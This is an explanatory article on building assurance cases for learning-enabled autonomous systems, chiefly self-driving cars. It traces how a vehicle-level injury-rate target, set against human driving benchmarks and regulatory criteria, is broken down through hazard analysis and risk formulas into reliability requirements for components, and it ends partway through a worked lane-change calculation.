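# Assurance cases for autonomous systems with learned components: from a system safety target to component reliability requirements

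## What an assurance case is and what learned components change

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated environment. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. British regulation makes safety cases mandatory for nuclear energy, as Dong, Huang and colleagues note in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). The railway, aviation and medical-device industries use them too. More recently, engineers have begun to write them for learning-enabled systems, which have at least one component produced by machine learning. Examples include a car that finds other vehicles with a neural network and an underwater robot that recognises objects in its camera images.

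Suppose an authority sets a maximum rate at which a self-driving car may injure people. That rate applies to the whole car, but the engineers who train its pedestrian detector need to know what share of pedestrians the detector may miss. Whoever judges the safety case needs a reason to believe that this share follows from the maximum injury rate and that the detector stays within it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

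The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British industry body, maintains the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), one of the standard texts on assurance cases. Its definition ties every case to a defined application in a defined environment, so a convincing case for a car on motorways does not cover the same car in a city. Within a case, a claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false. Evidence is a test report, analysis or other record that supports a claim. The argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence and smaller claims to a larger claim.

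*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives the car in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away but stays ready to take over. In the paper's example specification, the system may operate only with all doors closed. A safety case could therefore contain the claim "the system never activates while a door is open". Two smaller claims would support it: the door switches report every open door, and the control software blocks activation when it receives such a report. Bench tests of the switches would be evidence for the first, and software test records would be evidence for the second.

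The large claim could be false even if both smaller claims are true. For example, a workshop command might start the system without going through the door check, and no amount of switch testing would reveal this. A careful author therefore adds a side-claim that the system cannot be started without the door check, and supplies evidence for it.

Most authors draw such arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. The safety consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), and researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. The elements correspond closely:

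| Role in the case | CAE | GSN | Door example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to support | Claim | Goal | The system never activates while a door is open |
| Reasoning step | Argument | Strategy | Follow the signal from door switch to activation |
| Supporting record | Evidence | Solution | Switch and software test reports |
| Setting of the statement | General-purpose "other" node | Context | This model, with production door switches |
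| Why the step is valid | Side-claim | Justification | No other route to activation exists |

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats claim trees as a simplified form of GSN with different symbols, and for most purposes the choice between them is a matter of habit. The last row of the table shows a difference that can matter. Dong and colleagues use a side-claim for an assumption that needs its own explicit support. In SCSC's mapping of GSN to a common data model, however, a GSN justification corresponds to an axiomatic claim, which the author asserts without further argument. An author who uses GSN and doubts a reasoning step should therefore write the doubtful point as a goal or attach a separate confidence argument, which the GSN standard also allows.

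Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* makes the argument node optional where the step will be obvious to the intended audience. With learned components, the step is rarely obvious. A result such as "the detector found 99.9% of vehicles in the test set" supports a claim about performance on the road only through several steps, each of which needs defending.

### Operating conditions and measures of failure

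The stated environment of a self-driving car is its operational design domain. This is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, such as road type, speed and weather. Werling and colleagues' example system operates in traffic jams on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, by day and by night, and in tunnels. In rain, before construction sites and before an exit, it must stay off or ask the driver to take over.

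A domain sets only a boundary, and the operational profile describes how common each situation is inside it, as a probability distribution over the inputs or situations that the system meets in use. Two owners of the same car share a domain but can have different operational profiles, because one may commute through a long tunnel while the other never enters one.

Engineers express failure in three different units, and mixing them up is an easy way to get a requirement wrong by orders of magnitude.

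A failure rate per hour suits a function that works continuously, such as following a truck, where a failure at any moment leads directly to a hazard and exposure therefore grows with time. If the function must respond only to an occasional event, such as a slower vehicle cutting in just ahead, a failure probability per demand is more suitable. Exposure then depends on the number of encounters, which are occurrences of a situation in which the system must respond correctly. Multiplying the failure probability per demand by the number of encounters per hour gives the failure rate per hour. For example, a system that encounters a situation ten times in a thousand hours and mishandles one encounter in a hundred fails in this way once in ten thousand hours on average.

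Conventions differ on where to draw the line between on-demand and continuous operation. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, classifies demands more frequent than once a year as "high demand" and treats them much like continuous operation. Werling and colleagues instead consider how long the situation lasts, and count failures per encounter when it is brief, even if a car will meet it many times a year.

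The third unit, failure probability per input, belongs to classifiers, components that assign each input to a category. Dong and colleagues define the misclassification probability, or pmi, as the probability that the classifier is wrong on the next input drawn from the operational profile:

$$\text{pmi} = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs, $I(x)$ equals 1 if the classifier gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the probability density of $x$ in use. The formula adds up the probability of all the inputs the classifier gets wrong. The pmi therefore depends on both the classifier and the profile. Suppose a vehicle detector errs on 1 image in 1,000 in the open and on 1 in 100 in tunnels. The same network has a pmi of about 0.0015 for a driver who spends 5% of the time in tunnels and 0.0055, nearly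 four times as high, for one who spends half the time there.

A pmi is also a probability per image, which must still be converted into a probability per encounter. The car takes dozens of images of a stopped vehicle as it approaches. Misclassifying one may do no harm, but low sun can cause the car to misclassify all of them. Dong and colleagues define pmi assuming that successive inputs are independent, but consecutive video frames are not.

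All three measures describe chance, and none of them is known exactly. Whether a sensor misses the next pedestrian is random, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. How often it misses pedestrians in general is fixed but unknown, and uncertainty about that rate is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge. A sensor that has missed none of 1,000 pedestrians may still have a miss probability above zero. Another 10,000 trials would narrow the range of plausible values without improving the sensor.

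Werling and colleagues concede that the line between randomness and lack of knowledge can be hard to draw. They hold that it is not crucial, because probability theory can combine both into the same estimate of risk. The distinction does matter for deciding what to do when the estimated risk is too high. If lack of knowledge dominates, the remedy is more data. If randomness dominates, the engineers have to change the system, since more data will not, for example, let a camera see around a corner.

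### What learning changes

In conventional engineering, each component has a written functional specification, and a reviewer can compare the code with it line by line. A learned component has a set of training examples instead. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) explains that this specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar scan. Safety then depends on assuming that the component is smooth, meaning that an input between known examples produces an output between theirs. This is hard to ensure for some learning algorithms. Engineers also cannot easily write down the property they want, because nobody knows how to state "there is a car in this image" as a condition on pixel values. Formal proof covers only narrow properties and does not scale to large networks, so testing is the main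 form of verification.

The errors of learned components also depend on context in ways that their makers may not foresee. Researchers found that one classifier built to tell bears from dogs was using snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Training for a low average error tends to favour accuracy on common cases over rare ones, so error rates rise when rare cases become more frequent. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used on a different mix of patients, such as military veterans. Engineers call this mismatch between the training data and the data encountered in use "distribution shift". An operational design domain only partly limits distribution shift, because new kinds of vehicles and objects also appear inside the domain. The system may also rely on a learned component to tell whether it is still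 inside the domain, for example to recognise rain when a car must not drive itself in rain.

Learned components still make errors after engineers have fixed every known fault. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most one metre. They write that no current perception system satisfies this requirement with certainty, and that intensive testing will always turn up violations. Engineers can reduce the number of violations by retraining on those cases, but the next unfamiliar combination of light, clothing and posture may produce another.

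A claim that such a component "detects pedestrians" therefore has to state a probability, the operating conditions, and the degree of confidence in the figure, because the component will not always detect them and "usually" is too vague. Sensor noise and the estimation errors of classical tracking filters also have to be described statistically, and Werling and colleagues found their statistical methods largely applicable whether or not a component was learned. There is no broadly accepted method for measuring the probability of ordinary programming faults, so developers control them through prescribed working methods, which are stricter for functions assigned a higher integrity level.

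Sources disagree about how far a probability can be trusted. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because the statistical assumptions behind them discount rare events. They say engineers must redesign these components to maintain verified accuracy throughout the operating domain. A BMW paper instead accepts imperfect components and arranges several of them so that one can fail without the car failing. The two positions are partly compatible, since the National Academies also want system designers to allow for imperfect perception. But redundancy does not protect against failures that affect all the components together, and engineers cannot check some of the assumptions involved, such as whether known novelties resemble future ones, before the system is in use.

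### The gap in the road-vehicle standards

Three publications of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to a car maker that needs to derive a limit for a neural network from a safety target for the vehicle.

The current edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, where a malfunction is a departure from specified behaviour. It takes the specification as given. Werling and colleagues point out that if nobody specified that the car must slow down for potholes, the analysis will never produce a safety requirement about potholes. The standard also assumes that developers resolve every error they find, which is workable for a memory fault but not for a pedestrian detector.

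ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers much of what ISO 26262 leaves out. It addresses harm from functional insufficiencies, meaning incomplete specifications and components that perform too poorly even though nothing in them is broken. For Level 3 and above, it calls for breaking down a quantitative criterion for the vehicle into performance that engineers can verify on each component. According to Werling and colleagues, it is vague about how to do this.

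ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both to AI components, chiefly those made by machine learning. Werling and colleagues at BMW read it as assuming that the breakdown into component requirements has already been done and that the AI component already has target error rates. On this reading, one document requires the breakdown without explaining how to do it, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes it is complete. Werling and colleagues propose their own framework, which may colour their criticism, but the criticism is specific enough to check against the standards.

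The gap mattered little for driver assistance. An attentive driver corrects most failures of a lane-keeping system, so the tolerable failure rate is high enough to demonstrate by driving the whole car. At Level 3, the system mostly cannot rely on the driver to correct its failures.

All three documents are under revision. On 14 October 2026, a twelve-week ballot opened on drafts of at least two parts of the next ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*. Both drafts still exclude nominal performance from their scope, meaning how well a system works when nothing is faulty. The second edition of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached the working draft stage in July 2026. A numbered series will follow ISO/PAS 8800. Its first two parts, registered on 7 October 2026, are ISO's *Road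 Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements and a safety lifecycle. Neither scope statement includes the breakdown of a vehicle-level criterion. A planned technical report, ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, might come closer to covering this, but work on it began only in June 2026.

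### From a target to a case

Engineers could test the finished car as a whole instead of breaking the safety target down into component requirements, but for a demanding target this would take a large fleet and many years. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap". Working through the components needs far less data, but it requires engineers to understand how the components combine.

Engineers start with a risk acceptance criterion, the rule for how much harm from the whole system is tolerable. They then search for hazard scenarios, situations in which a particular wrong behaviour could cause harm, and give each a risk budget, its share of the tolerable total. From the budget they calculate how often the system may respond wrongly, and they divide that limit among the components, giving each a requirement that defines what counts as failure. If a learned component cannot meet its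 requirement, a simpler monitor or fallback may provide part of the required safety. Testing, robustness analysis and operating experience provide the evidence, and the assurance case connects it to the target. Reviewers then look for weaknesses, and monitoring in the field shows whether the assumptions still hold. The order can change, since measurements late in a project often force engineers to move budget from one scenario to another.

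Dong and colleagues take a similar approach for a simulated underwater vehicle. Werling and colleagues illustrate most steps of the BMW framework with one situation. The car is in a traffic jam, following the vehicle ahead at low speed. Another vehicle has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the car's lane. The vehicle ahead steers around the stopped vehicle, revealing it. If the car continues along the centre of its lane, it will hit the stopped vehicle, whose driver can do nothing to prevent the collision. Werling and colleagues say that they sacrificed some realism for clarity, especially in the numerical values, so their figures for this situation are illustrative and should not be taken for those of the production car.

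## Setting a numerical safety target for the whole system

The engineering standards leave car makers to decide how much risk is tolerable. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) found no explicit risk acceptance criterion in ISO 26262. The standard prescribes measures that engineers trust to make a car safe enough, but it does not quantify how much risk those measures remove or how much may remain. For driver assistance, the driver's own ability served as the reference. Level 3 systems have no such reference, so ISO 21448 requires their makers to define a criterion.

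An acceptance criterion has to state what it limits. ISO 21448 defines the term by reference to risk, and therefore to harm to people. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the standard also applies it to hazards, hazardous events and the behaviour of the car. For example, "at most one needless emergency braking in 10,000 hours" limits behaviour. Deriving a limit on harm from it also requires an estimate of how often such braking injures someone. A target for the whole system is clearer if it sets a maximum frequency of injuries of a given severity, from which limits on behaviour can be derived.

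### Four principles for accepting risk

ISO 21448 lists four principles that a manufacturer may use to derive its criterion, and it permits others. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that these principles require different data.

| Principle | Rule | Data needed | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reduce risk until going further would take unreasonable cost or effort | Cost and effect of each further safety measure | Any risk that is too costly to remove |
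| At least as safe as a comparable system (GAMAB or GALE) | Match an established system | Accident record or acceptance criteria of that system | As much harm as the established system causes |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Do not significantly raise the risk of the people least likely to die | Natural death rates and each person's hours of exposure | A small addition to each person's yearly risk |
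| Positive risk balance | Cause less harm on average than human drivers | Human crash rates and an estimate for the new system | New kinds of crash, if total harm falls |

ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) comes from British law, and the nuclear industry uses it. It sets no fixed number because the risk it allows depends on the price of safety equipment. If a second lidar drops from the price of the car to the price of a tyre, a risk that was acceptable without it may become unacceptable. ALARP is therefore most useful below a numerical limit on risk, where it requires engineers to make cheap improvements even after they have met the target.

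French law requires new railway systems to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The US Food and Drug Administration applies a similar test, called substantial equivalence, to new medical devices. Such tests are hard to apply to a car that drives itself while the driver looks away, because it is hard to find an established system to compare it with.

MEM limits the risk to each person, so converting it into a rate per hour requires assuming how many hours a year that person spends in the car. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 people in the safest age group die each year, and that an authority lets a new technology add a twentieth of this, or 1 in 100,000. The limit is then 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour for someone who spends 200 hours a year in the car, and ten times higher for someone who spends 20.

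Dong and colleagues consider average human performance the most promising basis for setting safety targets for many learning-enabled systems. They cite studies of self-driving cars whose targets range from matching human drivers to a hundredfold improvement on them, and medical studies that use doctors' performance as a benchmark.

### BMW's criterion

Werling and colleagues use positive risk balance and measure harm in injuries per hour of driving. They grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which crash researchers use worldwide and which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). For their example, they assume that accident statistics show 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in an estimated 10⁹ hours of manual driving. These figures are illustrative. They calculate the rate for the middle level, and the other two follow in the same way:

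| Injury level | AIS grade | Count in 10⁹ hours | Human rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight or worse | 1 and above | 750 + 140 + 10 = 900 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Severe or worse | 3 and above | 140 + 10 = 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fatal | 5 and above | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The paper's prose calls the middle level "slight injuries and higher", but the sum counts only severe injuries and deaths.

The system must then beat the human rate at each level by a safety factor:

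$$k_s \cdot \lambda_{x,\text{system}} < \lambda_{x,\text{human}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of incidents per hour, $x$ is the injury level, and $k_s$ is a factor greater than 1. With $k_s = 2$, for example, the system must cause fewer than 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour, or one in about 13 million hours. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for 200 hours a year would reach that limit with three such injuries every two years.

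The condition applies at each severity level, so a system that halves slight injuries but doubles deaths does not meet it. Werling and colleagues define each level to include all worse injuries, for mathematical convenience. The probability of a slight or worse injury only rises with impact speed, so it is easier to model than the probability of a slight injury alone, which eventually falls as severe injuries take its place.

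The safety factor has to cover error in the estimated human rate, among other things. Ten deaths are a small sample. If deaths occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 5 to 18 per 10⁹ hours, so a factor of 2 roughly covers the possibility that human drivers are safer than the observed rate. For the 150 severe or fatal injuries, the interval is much narrower, from about 127 to 176.

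Betschinske and colleagues analyse an example in ISO 21448 that applies this caution to the choice of data. It concerns automatic emergency braking and measures human performance as the distance driven per rear-end collision. The engineer divides the highest plausible distance by the lowest plausible number of collisions. If a country's drivers cover 700 to 750 billion km a year and have 300,000 to 350,000 rear-end collisions, the benchmark is one collision in 2.5 million km. The central estimates would give one in about 2.2 million km, which is easier to match. A safety factor can then make the target stricter, and a second factor adjusts for collisions that followed justified braking.

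In that example, the car may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This target is cautious because most needless braking does not end in a collision. But it is also lenient, because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision and so prevents fewer than the benchmark counts. Betschinske and colleagues suggest a further factor to correct for this. A stricter target, however, takes more driving to demonstrate.

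### A limit for each class of incident

BMW's three levels distinguish how badly people are hurt, but not who they are or how it happened. The quantitative risk norm, which Warg and colleagues proposed, sets a maximum frequency for each class of incident. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, apply it to collisions with pedestrians. They use impact speed to define the classes because it correlates strongly with severity, and base the limits on Swedish injury data and an estimate of total driving hours:

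| Speed at which the car hits a pedestrian | Minimum average time between such impacts |
|---|---|
| Under 10 km/h | 100,000 hours |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours |
| Over 40 km/h | 1 billion hours |

Each step of 10 km/h makes the limit ten times stricter. Such round numbers must reflect a judgement about tolerable harm as well as the injury data.

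Engineers can compare these limits directly with simulated impact speeds, without first calculating how many people each impact would injure. Krook and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that uses the norm to set driving speed. Engineers simulate how well the car brakes for a pedestrian from each starting speed. If driving at a given speed on a particular road would cause impacts in any class more often than the norm allows, the car may not drive that fast there.

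A norm can also protect a particular group, because good results for car occupants cannot offset a breach of the pedestrian limits. The pedestrian limits together allow about 1.1 impacts in 100,000 hours, nearly all at low speed. However, if engineers add similar limits for cyclists, motorcyclists and occupants, the system could meet every limit and still cause more harm overall than human drivers do. To prevent this, a builder can also require positive risk balance for the total. The next step in the analysis is to divide each limit among hazard scenarios.

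### Where the human benchmark can mislead

Human and automated driving must be compared under similar conditions. BMW's example system stays off in rain, so the human data should exclude rain too. Suppose that 30 of the 150 severe or fatal injuries happened in rain, which accounted for 5% of the hours. Without the rain, human drivers caused 120 such injuries in 0.95 × 10⁹ hours, or about 1.26 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the correct target is 16% stricter than it would be with rain included. Werling and colleagues note that narrowing the operational design domain usually reduces risk more than any other measure, but it can also tighten the target if people crash less in the conditions that remain.

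The European Transport Safety Council raised a similar concern about draft European rules. It warned that road safety could get worse if a manufacturer used decades-old national figures for whole vehicle categories to set the criterion for automated valet parking. It wanted recent accident data for the actual area and service, and a target stricter than current performance.

The comparison must also include the same types of crashes for human drivers and the automated system. Werling and colleagues exclude collisions that other road users cause through misconduct and that the system cannot prevent, so the human count must exclude them too. If other road users caused half of the 150 injuries in this way, a target of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would let the automated car cause twice as many severe injuries as the human drivers it replaces.

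Official statistics omit many crashes. The UK government's consultation on safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), acknowledges that official figures may not represent the full range of collisions in Great Britain, and that problems at some police forces have made regional records unreliable. It expects little effect on national trends but some effect on local comparisons, which a system limited to certain roads needs. Missing crashes make human drivers look safer and the target stricter. An automated car may log every minor contact, so comparing slight-injury rates can be biased against it. Police are more likely to record deaths and severe injuries, but these are rarer and give less precise rates. An error in the estimated driving hours can make the target too strict or too lenient.

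The target also depends on which drivers are used as the benchmark. An average over all drivers includes people who are drunk, distracted or speeding. Suppose they account for 10% of the hours and 60 of the 150 injuries. The remaining drivers cause 90 injuries in 0.9 × 10⁹ hours, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Matching them requires a safety factor of 1.5 on the average rate, before any allowance for statistical error. This factor would be hard to calculate from real data, because it requires an estimate of how many hours sober and attentive people drive.

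An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. For example, human drivers in a city might severely injure 100 car occupants and 50 pedestrians in a given number of hours, while automated cars severely injure 40 occupants and 80 pedestrians in the same number of hours. Total injuries would be 20% lower with automated cars, which satisfies a positive risk balance, but pedestrian injuries would be 60% higher. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the UK government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* adds legal, regulatory and wider ethical issues to the question of what is safe enough.

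Separate figures for each group of road users are possible once a fleet is large. The UK consultation cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes overall, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists. This is good evidence that Waymo did not achieve its lower average at the expense of pedestrians. The consultation notes that the results may not apply to other operators or to British roads.

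Sometimes there is no human benchmark. Dong and colleagues found no performance records for human divers or operators from which to set a target for their underwater inspection robot. Their framework also allows comparison with systems that do not use machine learning, so a builder without a human benchmark could look for the accident record of remotely controlled vehicles doing the same work. If that is missing too, the target rests on judgement, and the assurance case should present it as an assumption.

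### What regulators require

The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests an indicative safety criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles. The figure appears in a footnote and is based on European accidents with buses, coaches, trucks and cars. BMW's Level 3 car falls under separate United Nations rules on automated lane keeping. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers must set their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of technology. They may use another metric if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

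That figure is not a safe default, because it is ten times the human death rate in BMW's illustrative traffic-jam example. A system that only just met it in those traffic jams would fail the regulation's own definition, which compares a system with human drivers in similar conditions. Putze and colleagues report that civil aviation requires the rate of each catastrophic failure condition to stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour, but that limit applies to one type of failure and cannot serve directly as a target for a whole vehicle.

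*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left the footnote unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, including that the car avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. An approval authority can check this in a set of test scenarios, but passing them does not establish a collision rate of zero, so the manufacturer still needs a numerical criterion for the remaining risk.

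The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems requires an automated system to be no less safe than a "competent and careful" human driver, which is a general standard instead of a number. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

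In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must have audited safety management systems covering the whole life of the automated driving system, and their virtual tests must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A parallel UN text, which countries would implement through their own rule-making, takes the same approach and sets no explicit performance metrics, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

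A proposed amendment to the guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes "competent and careful" as a general comparator and requires manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may model a reference driver, assess behaviour or combine several approaches, and the guidance does not recommend one over the others. A safety case under these rules therefore has to justify the choice of benchmark as well as the result.

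Great Britain has considered a numerical target and decided against it for now. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and making roads safer overall. The draft principles in *Automated vehicles*, published on 17 June 2026, set the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers, which the government considers higher than the average. Under these principles, automated vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, and comparisons should use data from similar places and circumstances, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

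The government says it has not set a numerical target because early deployments will be too small to show statistically whether a vehicle meets it, a fair benchmark is hard to set, and collision data will be available only after authorisation. It will instead assess behaviour such as hazard perception and vehicle control, reasoning that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This is a reasonable way to find bad driving, but it can easily miss rare failures, since a car that fails to detect one stopped vehicle in 100,000 could drive impeccably throughout a long assessment. A manufacturer that wants to know before release whether such a failure rate is tolerable still has to set its own numerical target.

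## From hazards to a limit on each dangerous behaviour

Once a manufacturer has set a maximum injury rate for the whole car, its engineers look for pairs of a situation and a wrong behaviour that could cause injuries, such as a vehicle stopped across the edge of the lane and a car that drives on regardless. Werling and colleagues ignore causes at this stage. A software bug, a blinded camera or a missing requirement could each make the car drive on, and for most dangerous behaviours of a Level 3 system no cause can be ruled out in advance. They also ignore conditions that make the wrong behaviour more likely without changing its consequences. Rain, for example, can delay braking but does not change what happens once the car has failed to brake. Leaving such conditions until later keeps the list of situations short enough to work through.

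### Searching with guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method chemical engineers developed in the 1970s, assumes that accidents begin with a deviation from what the designers intended. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues describe the method in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). A team of specialists draws the system as a set of nodes, each with a function, and the flows between them. The team lists attributes of each node or flow, such as the value of the data, and combines them with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" and "early". For every deviation this produces, the team asks what could cause it, what harm could follow and what would prevent it.

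Dong and colleagues used the method on their simulated underwater robot, which has to recognise and inspect assets such as oil pipelines and power cables without coming too close. One entry reads:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Flow | From object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning |
| Attribute | Data value |
| Guide word | Wrong value |
| Cause | Misclassification |
| Consequences | Erratic navigation, unsafe distance to assets, collision with assets, failed inspection |
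| Mitigations | Acoustic guidance, a minimum classifier reliability for critical objects, keeping the maximum safe distance when uncertain |

Other guide words on the same flow are "no value" and "too late". The team usually goes through the system more than once, because mitigations can add new safety properties that also need analysis.

The entry gives misclassification as the cause but does not explain why the classifier errs. Qi and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis on the process that produced the network and, if necessary, on its layers. They add guide words, including "incapable", for data that nobody can label, and "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered. Applying "wrong" to labelling gives the deviation "wrong label", which lowers the network's accuracy. Checking the labels could catch it. Qi and colleagues assume that hazards are easier to mitigate at the level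 of the whole system, so a team can stop there if nothing dangerous remains. They also admit that choosing guide words is quite subjective, so two competent teams may produce different lists.

A HAZOP entry does not show which cause leads to which consequence. To make this explicit, Dong and colleagues write out chains of events. One chain leads from a misclassified asset, through three intermediate events, to the loss of a safe distance. For this robot, it could run like this:

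1. The classifier mistakes a pipeline for something else.
2. The path planner does not apply the minimum distance for assets.
3. The planner sets a waypoint too close to the pipeline.
4. The controller steers the robot to the waypoint.
5. The robot is closer to the pipeline than the minimum distance.

Engineers can use a chain written this way to see where to break it. Retraining the classifier makes the initial mistake rarer, while an acoustic sensor could detect that the waypoint is too close even if the classifier is wrong. Each chain later becomes one path in a fault tree.

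For a car, engineers can apply guide words to manoeuvres instead of data flows. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* recommends describing what the vehicle does and where, looking systematically for deviations, and checking which deviations are dangerous in which scenarios. Applying the guide word "no" to "brake or steer for an obstruction" gives the behaviour in BMW's traffic-jam example. An alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the control loop and looks for unsafe control actions, such as a brake command that comes too late. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to conduct and communicate than STPA. The University of York guidance cites an analysis of unsafe control actions that found over 1,000 causal factors.

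Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, doubt that simple HAZOP-style failure modes suit automated driving. A fault that limits a car's braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt is a hazard with a human at the wheel, because the driver expects the car to brake harder. An automated car that detects the fault can drive more slowly and leave a larger gap. This is a good reason to follow BMW and define hazards by the behaviour of the whole car, since driving into a stopped vehicle is dangerous whether or not the car has detected a brake fault.

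### Two formulas for the rate of harm

A HAZOP gives no frequencies. Werling and colleagues calculate them with one of two formulas, depending on how long the situation lasts. For a short event, such as a slower vehicle cutting in just ahead, the formula is:

$$\lambda_{i,s} = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i$$

Here $\lambda_{i,s}$ is the number of level-$i$ injuries per hour that scenario $s$ causes, and $\lambda_s$ is the number of times per hour the scenario occurs. Of the three probabilities, $p_b$ is the probability that the car behaves wrongly in the scenario, $p_c$ that wrong behaviour leads to a collision, and $p_i$ that the collision causes a level-$i$ injury.

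For a continuous task, such as following a truck, the formula is:

$$\lambda_{i,s} = p_s \cdot \lambda_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i$$

In this case, $p_s$ is the share of driving time spent in the scenario, and $\lambda_b$ is the number of wrong behaviours per hour spent in it.

Engineers set the left-hand side to the scenario's risk budget and solve for $p_b$ or $\lambda_b$, which gives the limit on the dangerous behaviour. BMW takes the scenario frequency from sources such as customer fleet data, the collision probability from simulations or simple approximations, and the injury probability from accident statistics and crash simulations.

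### Accept the risk, change the product or set a requirement

Engineers can first assume that the system does nothing to help, and set $p_b$ to 1. If the resulting risk is a small fraction of the total, they can accept it. In BMW's illustrative example, a tree falls onto the motorway between the car and the vehicle ahead. One such fall was recorded on German motorways in ten years, and the engineers cautiously assumed one every five years. Allowing for the total number of lanes, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speed in traffic jams, they estimated that a given car would meet this situation 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. If a collision is certain and the probability of severe injury is 0.1, the rate is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour. That is 0.4% of the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ from the same set of examples, so they set no requirement for falling trees.

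A single observed event is weak evidence, but the decision does not require an exact figure. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, with a tree falling about every two years, the risk would be only about 1% of the human rate. But accepted risks add up, and a hundred scenarios like this one would use 80% of a target set at half the human rate. Werling and colleagues do not allow this shortcut for continuous tasks, because these take up too much driving time.

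If the risk is too high, engineers can change the product. BMW's example is a Level 3 system that changes lanes by itself. The paper gives no figures, but suppose that another vehicle is alongside for half of the driving time, that every wrong lane change then causes a collision, and that 1 in 100 of these collisions severely injures someone. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ severe injuries per hour, the limit is:

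$$\lambda_b = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.5 \times 1 \times 0.01} = 2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

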